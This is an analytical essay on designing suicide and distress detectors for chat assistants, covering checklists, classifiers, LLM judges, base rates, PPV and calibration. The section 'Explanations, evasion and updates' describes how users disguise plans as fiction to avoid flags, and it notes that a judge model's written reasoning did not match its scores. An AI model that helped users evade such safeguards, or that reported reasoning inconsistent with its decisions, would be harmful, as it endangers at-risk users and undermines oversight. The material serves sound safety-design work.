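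The appraisal covered only models with statistically learned weights. It left out checklists and clinicians' unaided judgment, so it doesn't show whether the five good models outperform either.

Both reviews concern prediction, sometimes years ahead, from health records, insurance claims and registries, while the banner only has to detect distress in what a user has just written. Spittal and colleagues suggest that machine learning might be more useful for finding risk factors that clinicians can do something about, since many of these are more common than suicide. Finding those risk factors is closer to marking the items on Martin's checklist.

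Two American studies found that combining methods helps. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (2022) found that, among 1,818 emergency patients, models trained on a short questionnaire improved prediction, especially when health records or clinicians' assessments were added. Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues (2022), in *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*, combined a structured interview with a model that uses health records. Across 120,398 hospital encounters, the combination performed better than either alone. In both studies, the second source added new information. The four designs for Martin's conversation all use the same transcript, so a provider can expect less from combining them.

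### Learning a checklist from data

Software can learn which items belong on a checklist and still give each one a single point. This is a third option, alongside a checklist that experts write and a model that learns everything.

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, a system that builds short checklists from hospital data. A language model is given descriptions of the data and summary statistics, but no individual patient's record, and proposes yes-or-no rules, such as whether a laboratory value is above some limit. Ordinary code then tests each rule on real patients' records and discards it if it hardly separates cases from non-cases or picks out nearly the same cases as a rule already on the list. A second language model rejects rules that make no clinical sense. A third assembles a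 checklist from the remaining rules and revises it after the code scores it.

The AgentScore paper compares AgentScore with three more flexible methods on eight tasks, none of them about mental health. The methods are logistic regression; a decision tree, which follows a sequence of questions; and AutoScore, which gives different numbers of points to different ranges of a variable. The table, which reports AUCs, also includes Optimal Checklists, an earlier method that learns lists from a fixed set of items and gives each item one point.

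| Task | AgentScore | Decision tree | Logistic regression | AutoScore | Optimal Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Chronic lung disease (COPD) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Heart failure | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Cancer | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
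| Lung | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Length of stay | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Need for drugs to raise blood pressure | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Mean | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

AgentScore beat logistic regression on four tasks and lost to it on four. On every task, at least one of the three flexible methods beat AgentScore, by 0.01 to 0.06, though picking the best of three after seeing the results exaggerates their advantage. Unit weights therefore reduced performance slightly on average, but noticeably on some tasks, such as kidney injury.

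This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because AgentScore could construct new items, such as the ratio of two measurements, while the other methods worked from a fixed set. Some of its success must come from better items. The gap between the two unit-weight methods, 0.71 against 0.62 on average, suggests how much the items matter. When a language model wrote the checklist without the tests on patient data, the mean AUC fell to 0.59. That result is a reason for providers to be cautious about using a chatbot's list of warning signs without testing it.

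One of AgentScore's lists also offers a solution to the problem of Ruth's plan. The list predicts death among people with cystic fibrosis and has a threshold of 2 points. A patient gets one point if a measure of lung function is at or below 50% of the expected value, and another if it is at or below 30%. Patients at or below 30% therefore reach the threshold on lung function alone, although every item is worth one point. Martin's checklist could work the same way if it had an item for any thought of ending one's life as well as the one for a stated plan. If Ruth's plan earned both points, her total would rise to 3 and she would see the banner. But a plan with no sign of hopelessness would still score only 2, so a separate rule for plans is safer.

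Eighteen clinicians compared AgentScore's lists, in which each item is worth one point, with lists that had unequal points. They were told to assume that both predicted equally well, and they preferred the one-point lists in 81% of comparisons. Part of the appeal is that a doctor at a bedside can add ones in her head. Software can add unequal points just as easily, so this advantage mostly disappears in a chat product.

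### When only part of a pattern carries over

A trained classifier can learn patterns that an additive score leaves out. It might learn that isolation matters a great deal late at night but hardly at all in the afternoon. Whether to keep such a pattern depends on how well it holds when the setting changes, such as when the assistant launches in another country.

The rule from Lin and colleagues, that keeping a pattern does harm when less than half of it carries over, comes from comparing squared errors. They divide the best possible prediction in each setting into a linear part, which is the same in both, and a nonlinear remainder. Call the remainder g in the old setting and h in the new one. A flexible model carries g into the new setting, so its avoidable error there is the average of (h − g)². A linear model leaves the remainder out, and its avoidable error is the average of h². Subtracting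 the second from the first gives

flexible error − linear error = average of g² − 2 × average of (g × h)

The linear model does better when this difference is positive, meaning the average of g × h is less than half the average of g². If the new pattern is a fixed fraction of the old one, the linear model does better when that fraction is below one half.

When data are limited, the flexible model's extra estimation error increases the fraction of the pattern that has to carry over for it to match the linear model. Suppose g² averages 0.04 and the flexible model's estimation error is 0.02 larger than the linear model's. The fraction that has to carry over is then 0.5 + 0.02 / (2 × 0.04) = 0.75. If the extra estimation error were 0.04, the whole pattern would have to carry over.

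This argument has limited force for a wellbeing trigger. It assumes the mix of features is the same in both settings and the linear part doesn't change. It also concerns average squared error, and Lin and colleagues warn that yes-or-no decisions and rare, severe failures need a different analysis. A classifier could have a higher average squared error and still catch more of the few conversations that matter most.

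Martin's score is linear in the five items, but a language model marks those items from what he writes, and its response to his words is highly nonlinear. If teenagers adopt a new slang term for suicide, the model may stop marking the items correctly, and adding up the marks won't correct the error.

A provider can test a classifier on conversations from a whole later month, or a whole country, that was left out of the training data. This shows how much of the classifier's advantage over a checklist remains when the conversations change. A random sample of conversations would resemble the training data, so the extra patterns the classifier learned would look useful even if they didn't hold elsewhere.

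### Detectors tested on messages and conversations

Some recent studies do test detection in text. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares a filter made by Verily with general safety filters from OpenAI and NVIDIA. Verily is a health technology company that employed eight of the paper's nine authors. Its filter uses the fourth design, in which a prompted language model makes the judgment, first deciding whether a message shows a crisis and then which kind.

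| Filter | Sensitivity, 1,800 Verily messages | Specificity, same messages | Sensitivity, 794 outside messages | Specificity, same messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| OpenAI | 41.9% | 99.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| NVIDIA | 75.9% | 75.6% | 90.7% | 88.6% |

The first set was easy to label. Language models wrote the messages, half of which involved crises, and 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright. The other half concerned matters such as appointments, insurance and test results. None of the messages portrayed someone who, like Martin, was miserable but safe. Two clinicians agreed almost perfectly on the labels, which is rare in this field and probably another sign that the set was easy.

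The second set came from NVIDIA's public safety data. On it, the Verily filter wrongly flagged about 56 of 397 non-crisis messages, compared with 7 of 900 in the first set, which was Verily's own. Its sensitivity stayed high, but its specificity was no longer clearly different from the other filters'. The low score for OpenAI's filter on the first set is partly unfair, since Verily's crises included categories that the general filters weren't built to cover. NVIDIA's filter had an advantage on the second set, because its developers had used some of those messages to train it.

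All of these were single messages in English, so the study can't show how any filter would handle distress that builds up over a conversation.

*MHDash* (Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues, 2026) used longer exchanges. The team, led from the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, took social media posts that psychology experts had labelled for risk and used GPT-4o to turn them into 1,000 ten-round conversations. They then compared two trained classifiers with six prompted language models on 150 conversations.

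Overall, the two trained classifiers chose the right risk level 68% of the time, against 23% to 35% for the language models. But both classifiers missed every severe case, while four of the language models caught all of them. The classifiers did better on moderate cases, catching 83% and 91% of them, against 22% to 57% for the language models.

The percentages imply that the test set contained only eight severe cases. The classifiers were trained on about 30, so a model may learn little about the rarest and most important category from 700 labelled conversations. Overall accuracy hid this failure, since a program that labelled every conversation as unrelated to suicide risk would have been right about 57% of the time.

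Four language models caught all eight severe cases, but that result also deserves some suspicion. A model can do this by calling a great many conversations severe, and these four chose the right risk level for only 23% to 28% of conversations. All of the language models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The classifiers' failure on a category with about 30 examples seems to be the result most likely to last.

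In a smaller study, Keeman and Keeman (2026) measured how closely GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed when grading 3,000 AI messages from scripted conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. *aipsy-judge* reports agreement of 0.80 on whether a crisis was present but only 0.24 on how empathetic the assistant's reply was, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Keeman and Keeman work at Keido Labs, which released its own judging model with the paper.

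This suggests that a provider should ask the model yes-or-no questions about something in the text, such as whether the user states a plan, and avoid asking for ratings of vague qualities. But models can agree and be wrong together. A psychologist who helped design the test marked 12 crises in 173 messages. These are the results for each model, counted against that one opinion:

| Model | Crises caught, of 12 | Flags the psychologist did not share |
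|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 8 |

Keeman and Keeman stress that the models erred toward flagging too much, which is safer for a first screen. The models still missed two or three of the 12 crises. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be far higher or lower.

The study is also relevant to equal weights, because averaging several models' ratings gives each model the same weight. Keeman and Keeman call this practice unsafe. Gemini rated the assistant's handling of crises almost two points higher than the psychologist did, on a scale from 0 to 5, which raised the average. On this measure the average agreed with the psychologist less well (0.47) than GPT-5.4 mini alone did (0.71), though the comparison covered only about 11 messages. But for the safety of advice and for how well the reply dealt with mixed emotions, the average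 agreed with the psychologist better than any single model did. Averaging works under much the same conditions as adding up items, and fails when one component is badly wrong on the cases that matter.

### Item by item or all at once?

The same language model could produce either the Ash researchers' single verdict or the answers to Martin's checklist, so the fairest comparison would have one model do both on the same conversations. None of the studies described here does this for users in distress. Taylor and colleagues come closest among the hospital studies, but the people who gave overall ratings in their study had information that the items didn't cover.

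In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested language models on 5,003 judgments about student essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and other texts. The models judged each text one criterion at a time, and then again with all the criteria shown together. The main conclusions were the same either way. But the models gave a separate verdict on each criterion both times, so the study doesn't compare adding up item scores with asking for one overall answer. It does suggest that a provider can ask about all five items in one request, which is cheaper.

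Rao and Callison-Burch mainly studied a cheaper kind of judge, a classifier that answers fixed questions with probabilities and writes no text. They tested two, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, without examples or tuning. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, but each classifier was significantly less accurate than a language model in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

Jev made all 5,003 judgments for about six cents. At that rate, marking five items in each of a million conversations would cost around $63, compared with $1,800 to $20,000 for the faster, cheaper language models in the study. Long chats would cost more, since the study's texts were mostly short. Still, an item checklist no longer has to be expensive, and a provider can mark items with a classifier without first collecting thousands of labelled cases. The provider would have to test the classifier on distressed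 users, because none of the study's texts came from a wellbeing trigger.

Letting the cheap classifier decide the clear cases and sending the doubtful ones to a language model saved money in the study but added little accuracy, at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. The two kinds of model tended to make the same mistakes. When Jev was confident and wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. A second model may therefore be a poor safeguard against the first one's mistakes, even if another company built it.

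The provider could answer the question for its own product with a few hundred labelled conversations. It would have one model mark the checklist items for each conversation and, in a separate request, give an overall verdict. It would then set the score's threshold so that both methods flag the same number of conversations, and closely read those that only one method flags.

### Explanations, evasion and updates

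Staff can check an item score more easily than an overall verdict. If the model has to quote the sentence behind each mark, ordinary code can confirm that the sentence exists, and a reviewer can see that the "goodbye" was to Martin's colleagues. A language model can also explain an overall verdict, but the explanation may not match the decision. Keeman and Keeman describe a conversation in which Claude identified the safety failure in its written reasoning but did not reflect it in its scores. A trained classifier usually gives only a probability, so a reviewer can't tell which part of the conversation to check.

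Some users will try to avoid a flag, particularly if it could alert a parent. A teenager who knows that a stated plan triggers the alert can leave the plan out, and no design can detect what he never writes. The designs differ more when he disguises the plan. Calling everything a short story may lead a language model to answer 0 or leave the items unmarked. That claim won't sway a small classifier, but the classifier may miss unfamiliar wording. Publishing the items makes evasion easier, though a provider can tell users what kind of statement leads to an alert without publishing its weights.

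Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy was lowest for users who described recovering from a crisis and for those who asked openly for help. It was higher in the 116 conversations in which the user tested the assistant's limits, for instance by presenting despair as fiction, so evasion may not be the largest source of error. When a man truthfully says he was in a dark place last week, the model still has to work out whether the danger has passed. For a checklist this is a matter of definition, so the item should specify whether an old plan counts.

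An update to a third-party model can change the results of any design that relies on it. Keeman and Keeman gave three models the same prompt and the same 3,000 messages, and the share flagged as a crisis ranged from 10.7% for GPT-5.4 mini to 16.2% for Claude. A provider that switched from GPT-5.4 mini to Claude would see about 50% more flags without changing its instructions. It could find out which item had changed if the model scored each item separately, but a single verdict would show only that the total had risen.

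A provider that runs a fixed copy of a model avoids unexpected changes from the supplier, but can still make its own mistakes. When Keeman and Keeman trained their first local judge, it matched the intended ratings better than before on some measures, but it left out the crisis flag on nearly every message. The flag came last in the required output, and the model had learned to finish early. Moving the flag to an earlier position fixed the problem. The overall score had gone up slightly, so someone watching only that score might have shipped the broken version.

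### A choice for each situation

For suicidal thoughts, a checklist can work much like an overall verdict. A provider can ask the model one precisely worded question, whether the user has expressed thoughts of ending their own life, and a "yes" should be enough to intervene, whatever the other answers are. Adding points makes more sense when the answer is unclear, as with Martin, or when no single remark could settle the matter, as with emotional reliance.

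The table assumes that a clear statement of suicidal thoughts always triggers the banner and that a stated plan always sends the conversation to a reviewer where human review exists. The designs below handle the remaining conversations. "Stable" means that the users, product and underlying model will stay much the same. The counts are of labelled true cases, not all conversations.

| True cases available | Setting | Mild action, such as a banner | Severe action, such as a message to a relative |
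|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | Either | Model-marked items with unit weights, or an overall verdict if it does better on the cases available | Use the score only to choose conversations for people to read |
| 100 to 1,000 | Changing | Unit weights, unless learned weights win on a later month | The same, with the marked sentences shown to the reviewer |
| 100 to 1,000 | Stable | Learned weights on the same items | Use the learned score to order the reviewers' queue |
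| More than 1,000 | Changing | Learned weights, or a trained classifier if its advantage survives in a new month or country | Let the better of the two choose conversations, and have people decide |
| More than 1,000 | Stable | A trained classifier, with separate results for the rarest and most serious cases | Let the classifier choose conversations, mark the items for the reviewer, and have people decide |

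The boundary at 100 comes from applying Dawes's figure of 15 to 20 observations per item to five items. The boundary at 1,000 is a guess, and a provider whose true cases include many different kinds of distress may need far more. A provider with 1,000 true cases, of which only 30 mention a plan, should use the first row for plans.

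## Working out what a flag means when true cases are rare

In the opening example, a checklist caught 80% of true cases, wrongly flagged 5% of other conversations, and had a PPV of 64%. That PPV depended on an invented base rate of 10%. If only 0.15% of conversations were true cases, the same checklist would have a PPV of about 2%.

Out of a million conversations, 1,500 would be true cases and 998,500 would not. The checklist would flag 80% of the true cases, which is 1,200, and 5% of the rest, which is 49,925. So only 1,200 of its 51,125 flags would be correct.

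### Bayes's rule

The same count works for any trigger. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then

PPV = b × s / [b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − c)]

Here b × s is the share of all conversations that are true cases and are flagged, and (1 − b) × (1 − c) is the share that are false alarms. This is a form of Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

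Dividing the true flags by the false ones gives a version that is easier to use:

odds after a flag = b / (1 − b) × s / (1 − c)

The first fraction is the prior odds, the odds before anyone looks at the flag, and the second is the likelihood ratio. For the checklist, the prior odds are 1,500 to 998,500, or about 1 to 666, and the likelihood ratio is still 16. Multiplying the two gives odds after a flag of 16 to 666, or about 1 to 42, which is again a PPV of about 2%.

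Spittal and colleagues did this calculation for predictions of suicide and self-harm over one year. Their figures show how much the same likelihood ratio can mean in one group and how little in another:

| What the algorithm predicts | Base rate | PPV, likelihood ratio 10 | PPV, likelihood ratio 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 51% |
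| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 91% |

The formula also shows why a PPV from a test can be misleading. If half of the test cases are true cases, the prior odds are 1 to 1, and a likelihood ratio of 10 gives a PPV of 91%. Verily's filter had a PPV of 99.2% on Verily's own test set, where half of the messages were crises. Nelson and colleagues projected that this would fall to 38% if 0.5% of messages were crises. Using the filter's results on the outside messages, they projected only 3.4%.

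### How rare are true cases?

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT:

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

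Some people appear in more than one row, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The 0.15% leaves out users who show only implicit signs, or who write about wanting to die without any plan or intent. The base rate would be higher for a banner meant for anyone with suicidal thoughts, though we can't tell from these figures by how much.

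OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that may change materially as its methods and users change, and says later measurements may not be comparable. It also cautions that small differences in measurement can greatly change the numbers when cases are this rare.

If 0.15% of users are true cases, a detector with a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.8% flags 2.34% of all users, nearly all of them wrongly. To recover the true rate, a provider has to subtract the expected false alarms, which depend on the specificity. If it believes the specificity is 97.9%, it will estimate a base rate of 0.26%, and if it believes 97.7%, it will estimate 0.04%. These estimates differ about sixfold, though each assumed specificity is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. OpenAI doesn't explain how it dealt with this, so its 0.15% estimate is best treated as a rough guide.

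In a footnote, OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Among 10,000 people, a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would probably find the one who is sick, but it would also flag about 100 who are healthy.

### A detector for 1.2 billion users

The number of weekly users has grown since OpenAI made its estimates. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* put it at 800 million that month, which would mean 1.2 million people with explicit signs of planning or intent. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts it at 1.2 billion. Assuming the share is still 0.15%, 1.8 million people a week are now true cases.

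Suppose OpenAI checked each user once a week with the detector above, whose accuracy comes from the suicide category of Verily's filter.

| Users in one week | True cases | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.74 million | 26.4 million | 28.1 million |
| Not flagged | 0.06 million | 1,171.8 million | 1,171.9 million |
| Total | 1.8 million | 1,198.2 million | 1,200 million |

The PPV is 1.74 / 28.1, or about 6%. A flag is still informative, because it raises the chance that someone is a true case from 1 in 667 to about 1 in 16. But for about 15 of every 16 flagged users, a message to the user's sister would be a mistake. About 59,000 true cases would also go unflagged every week.

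The test results behind this calculation are for single messages and may not hold for users. They also vary with the messages tested. The 97.8% specificity comes from 898 messages that the filter had already flagged as some kind of crisis, so it mostly measures how well the filter distinguishes suicide from other emergencies, such as abuse or psychosis. Across all 1,800 messages, the suicide category had 94.4% sensitivity and 99.0% specificity, which would give 12 million false alarms a week and a PPV of 12%. On the outside messages, the filter looked for any crisis and had 85.9% specificity, which would give 169 million false alarms a week and a PPV of 1%.

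So plausibly between about one in eight and one in a hundred flags are correct, before we allow for the difference between messages and users. Nelson and colleagues conclude that false alarms rule out fully autonomous use and that people need to check the alerts. Requiring that check is clearly right before messaging a relative, but it seems too strict for showing a helpline banner.

The detector's PPV would be different for a provider with different users. On an app for people in severe distress, where perhaps 5% of weekly users are true cases, the PPV would be 70% if the detector's accuracy stayed the same. Its accuracy would probably fall, because many of the other users would be miserable without being suicidal, and they are harder to distinguish from true cases than people who are asking for recipes.

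### What a second check adds

One remedy is to check every flag with a second detector. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and makes its errors independently, so that a user who isn't a true case has a 2.2% chance of a false alarm from it whether or not the first detector flagged them.

The second detector would then confirm 1.68 million of the 1.74 million true flags and only 0.58 million of the 26.4 million false ones, for a PPV of 74%. Each positive result multiplies the odds of a true case by about 44, so the odds rise from 1 to 666 before any check to nearly 3 to 1 after two. But the number of missed cases would roughly double, to 117,000, because both detectors would have to flag someone before they received help.

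Two models that read the same conversation won't make independent errors. If a user is writing a convincing first-person short story and never mentions that it's fiction, both models have the same misleading evidence. They have probably also learned from similar text, so the same phrases may trigger flags from both. The models in Rao and Callison-Burch's study similarly tended to share mistakes. Verily's and OpenAI's filters both raised many more false alarms on the outside messages than on Verily's own, as we would expect if some messages were hard for both.

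The benefit of the second check depends on how often it repeats the first one's false alarms. In this table, it always confirms 96.7% of the true flags:

| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms left | PPV after both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% (independent errors) | 0.58 million | 74% |
| 10% | 2.6 million | 39% |
| 50% | 13.2 million | 11% |
| 90% | 23.7 million | 7% |

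Even a repeat rate of 10% cuts the PPV to about half of what it would be if the detectors' errors were independent. A provider can measure this rate by having people label a random sample of the first detector's flags and then running the second detector on them. Testing the second detector on ordinary conversations would miss the problem, since most of them are easy to classify.

Running the same model several times is an even weaker check. *Beyond Simulations* counts a session as flagged when the same language-model judge flags it in at least three of four runs. If the runs were independent, this rule would cut a false-alarm rate of 2.2% to about 1 in 24,000. In practice, repeated runs help when the verdict changes by chance, but a model that wrongly flags a short story once will usually flag it again.

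A second check is more useful when it brings in new evidence, such as the user's answer to a direct question. A human reviewer has the same transcript as the models but may catch some of their mistakes by reading it differently.

People can't check this many flags, though. If each review took three minutes, 28.1 million flags a week would require about 35,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI sends only some flags to people, such as those that could lead to a Trusted Contact alert, but its reviewers may still struggle. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. Automated checks therefore have to remove most of the false alarms before people review the flags.

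### Checking every message

So far, each user has had one check a week. A trigger that checks every message has many more chances to make a mistake. If the false-alarm rate per message is f and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n messages is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Messages | False-alarm rate of 0.1% per message | False-alarm rate of 2.2% per message |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 20% |
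| 100 | 9.5% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% |

At a specificity of 99.9%, a user who sends 1,000 messages in a few months would more likely than not see at least one mistaken banner. To reduce that chance to 1%, the provider would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 messages.

Errors within one person's conversations aren't independent either, but here the dependence reduces the number of people affected. Suppose that 1% of users write dark fiction and trigger a false alarm on 10% of their messages, while nobody else ever triggers one. The average rate is still 0.1% per message. After 100 messages, nearly all of the fiction writers will have had a false alarm, but they make up only 1% of users, whereas independent errors would have affected 9.5%. But the fiction writers will see a banner on about every tenth message unless the provider limits how often it appears.

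Repeated checks also help find true cases. If a trigger catches half of all alarming messages and someone sends three of them, it has an 87.5% chance of catching at least one, provided its misses are independent. A provider therefore can't work out either error rate per user from the per-message rate alone. It has to measure both over whole conversations, or over whatever period each flag covers.

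The base rate also depends on whether the detector flags users or messages. The same detector that has a PPV of 6% for users has a PPV of only 2% for messages, because OpenAI's base rate for messages is 0.05%. Predicting over a shorter period also lowers the base rate. Spittal and colleagues note that 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks. With a likelihood ratio of 20, the PPV falls from 58% for the year to 30% for the four weeks, although a warning would be most useful in the first weeks.

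### When the score measures length

An additive score has a further problem if its total can only grow. Suppose that in an ordinary conversation each of the five items on Martin's checklist has a 0.5% chance of getting a mark in any one message, either because the user said something relevant or because the model misread it. The marks are independent, and an item that has one keeps its point until the conversation ends. The chance that the total has reached the threshold of 3 then depends heavily on length:

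| Messages so far | Chance of a total of 3 or more |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 31% |
| 200 | 74% |
| 300 | 92% |

These users don't get worse as the conversation continues. By message 300, the score mainly identifies people who talk to the assistant a lot. Some of them may well be lonely, so conversation length could be slightly informative. If so, the provider should make it a separate item and test it.

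Providers have better options than simply dividing the total by the number of messages. That would penalise someone like Ruth, because every further question about recipes would lower her score.

**Time windows.** The provider can count only items from the last 20 messages, or the last 24 hours. With a 20-message window, the chance of being over the threshold at any given moment stays at 0.7% however long the conversation gets. The chance of reaching it at least once over 300 messages is roughly a quarter, still high but far below 92%. However, a window can miss signs that are further apart. For its safety summaries, OpenAI asked mental health experts how much earlier context might be relevant and how long the model should consider it. Asking experts, then testing the window on conversations where the danger emerged slowly, is probably the right way to choose it.

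Points can also decay gradually. If they halve every 24 hours, a loss mentioned yesterday counts for 0.5 and one mentioned two days ago for 0.25. If a score adds a point for every new remark, a user who collects half a point a day on average would have 15 points after a month without decay, but with decay his total settles at about 0.5 / ln 2, or 0.7. The provider has to set a threshold of 3 slightly lower to allow for decay, because three signs spread over an hour add up to only about 2.96.

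The provider can reset a user's risk score to zero when a new conversation starts or when a reviewer decides that a flag was a false alarm. If a short story caused the false alarm, resetting after the review prevents it from triggering another flag at the next message. Resetting at every new conversation is riskier, since a user may mention a plan in one chat and ask a worrying question in another an hour later.

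A stated plan should count toward the score for longer than a mention of a lonely evening. The provider could keep the plan active until the user has answered a direct question about it or a reviewer has read the conversation, and apply the window or decay only to weaker items.

### Why better weights don't solve the problem

Changing the weights changes which conversations the trigger flags, and so its sensitivity and specificity, but not the base rate. With a base rate of 0.15%, a trigger needs a likelihood ratio of about 666 for half its flags to be correct, and about 6,000 for 90% to be correct. The detector in the example has a likelihood ratio of 44.

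Catching every true case would raise the detector's PPV only from 6.2% to 6.4% if its specificity stayed the same. For PPV to reach 50% at the current sensitivity, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2.2% to 0.15%.

A stricter threshold can achieve that, but it usually misses more cases, as Spittal and colleagues point out. OpenAI's filter illustrates the trade-off. On Verily's messages, it raised only one false alarm in 900, so its projected PPV at a base rate of 0.5% was 68%, compared with 38% for Verily's filter. But it missed 58% of the crises, partly because it wasn't built to look for some of them. The 68% estimate is also imprecise because it is based on a single false alarm, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 30% to 95%.

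The items also limit how high the PPV can be. Each of the 32 possible combinations of Martin's items has its own PPV. The weights and threshold determine which combinations lead to a flag, so the overall PPV of the flags is an average over those combinations. Whatever the weights, it can't exceed the PPV of the best combination. If even that combination usually produces a false alarm, the provider needs better items or a more accurate way of marking them.

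An item with very high specificity can have a high PPV even when true cases are rare. Suppose the model marks hopelessness in 70% of true cases and 5% of other conversations. The likelihood ratio is 14, and the PPV of that item on its own is 2%. If the model marks a stated plan in 60% of true cases but only 1 in 10,000 others, the likelihood ratio is 6,000 and the PPV is 90%. Unit weights ignore this difference by giving both items one point, while learned weights or a separate rule for plans can use it. But the 1 in 10,000 is invented, and fiction, song lyrics and questions about a friend could easily make the real rate higher. At 1 in 1,000, the PPV of a stated plan would fall to 47%.

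## Turning points into probabilities and setting the threshold

A PPV describes all of a trigger's flags together, but to choose a threshold, a provider needs to know how likely a conversation is to be a true case at each possible score. The provider can estimate this from a set of labelled conversations, but not from Martin's 3 out of 5 alone.

### A probability for every score

Suppose a provider uses Martin's checklist to score 100,000 randomly drawn conversations, and reviewers who label all of them find 1,000 true cases. These figures are invented, and the 1% base rate would suit an app whose users are in distress more often than ChatGPT users are.

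| Score | Conversations | True cases | Observed rate | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80,000 | 40 | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 14,000 | 110 | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4,500 | 230 | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 1,100 | 330 | 30% | 28% |
| 4 | 300 | 200 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 100 | 90 | 90% | 96% |

The simplest method is to use the observed rate at each score as the probability for that score, so Martin's score of 3 gives a probability of 30%. Each additional point changes the probability by a very different amount. Going from 0 to 1 adds less than one percentage point, while going from 2 to 3 adds 25.

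Observed rates need plenty of cases. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, about three would score 4 and one would score 5, so the rates at those scores would be mostly luck. A logistic fit copes better with small samples because it estimates two numbers instead of six. For this table it gives

log odds of a true case = −7.06 + 2.03 × score

so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 7.6. The assumption that every point has the same effect is only roughly right here. The fit gives 75% at a score of 4, where the observed rate is 67%, and it expects 69 true cases at a score of 0, where there are 40. With 1,000 true cases the provider should use the observed rates, but with 50 it would probably do better with the fit.

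Few providers will want to label 100,000 conversations. They could label all 1,500 that score 3 or more and a random sample of the rest, then weight each sampled conversation by the number it represents. Without that weighting, the estimated base rate from 1,500 high-scoring and 1,500 low-scoring conversations would be about 21%.

Ruth's score of 2 gives her a probability of 5%, which is far too low for someone who has stated a plan. The 5% is an average over ten possible pairs of items, so a plan and hopelessness get the same probability as a lost job and a lonely week. The checklist can be badly wrong about Ruth and still be moderately calibrated, meaning that the observed rate matches each predicted probability. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this from strong calibration, where the rate matches for every combination of items, and calls strong calibration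 utopian.

### Checking the probabilities on new conversations

By definition, the observed rates match the conversations they came from, but they may not match next month's conversations or those in another product. There are three ways to check.

Calibration on average compares the number of true cases the probabilities predict with the number reviewers find. Suppose the provider reuses the table in a general-purpose assistant where only 0.15% of conversations are true cases. If the items distinguish true cases as well as before, the table predicts about 729 true cases in 100,000 conversations, but reviewers find 150. The ratio of observed to predicted cases is 0.21 instead of 1.

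The calibration slope measures whether the predictions are spread out by the right amount. To find it, the provider fits

log odds of a true case = α + β × log odds of the predicted probability

where β is the slope and should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. If the provider predicts 0.1% for one group and 90% for another, and the true rates are 0.5% and 60%, the slope is 0.63. For calibration on average, *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* fixes β at 1 and estimates only α, which should be 0. In the general-purpose assistant, α is −1.91, because the predictions are too high, but the slope is still 1.

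A calibration plot puts the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis, so good predictions lie on the diagonal. The plot can show errors that don't appear in the average or slope. On its own data, the logistic fit above has exactly the right average prediction and a slope of exactly 1, yet its points for scores of 4 and 5 lie below the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 true cases and 200 non-cases for a precise curve. At a base rate of 0.15%, finding 200 true cases means labelling about 133,000 randomly drawn conversations. A provider with far fewer true cases can reasonably check only the average and the slope.

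*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to testing models on new data, recommends reporting these measures for important subgroups too. It advises against the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, a common alternative, because its result depends on an arbitrary grouping of people and doesn't show the size or direction of the error.

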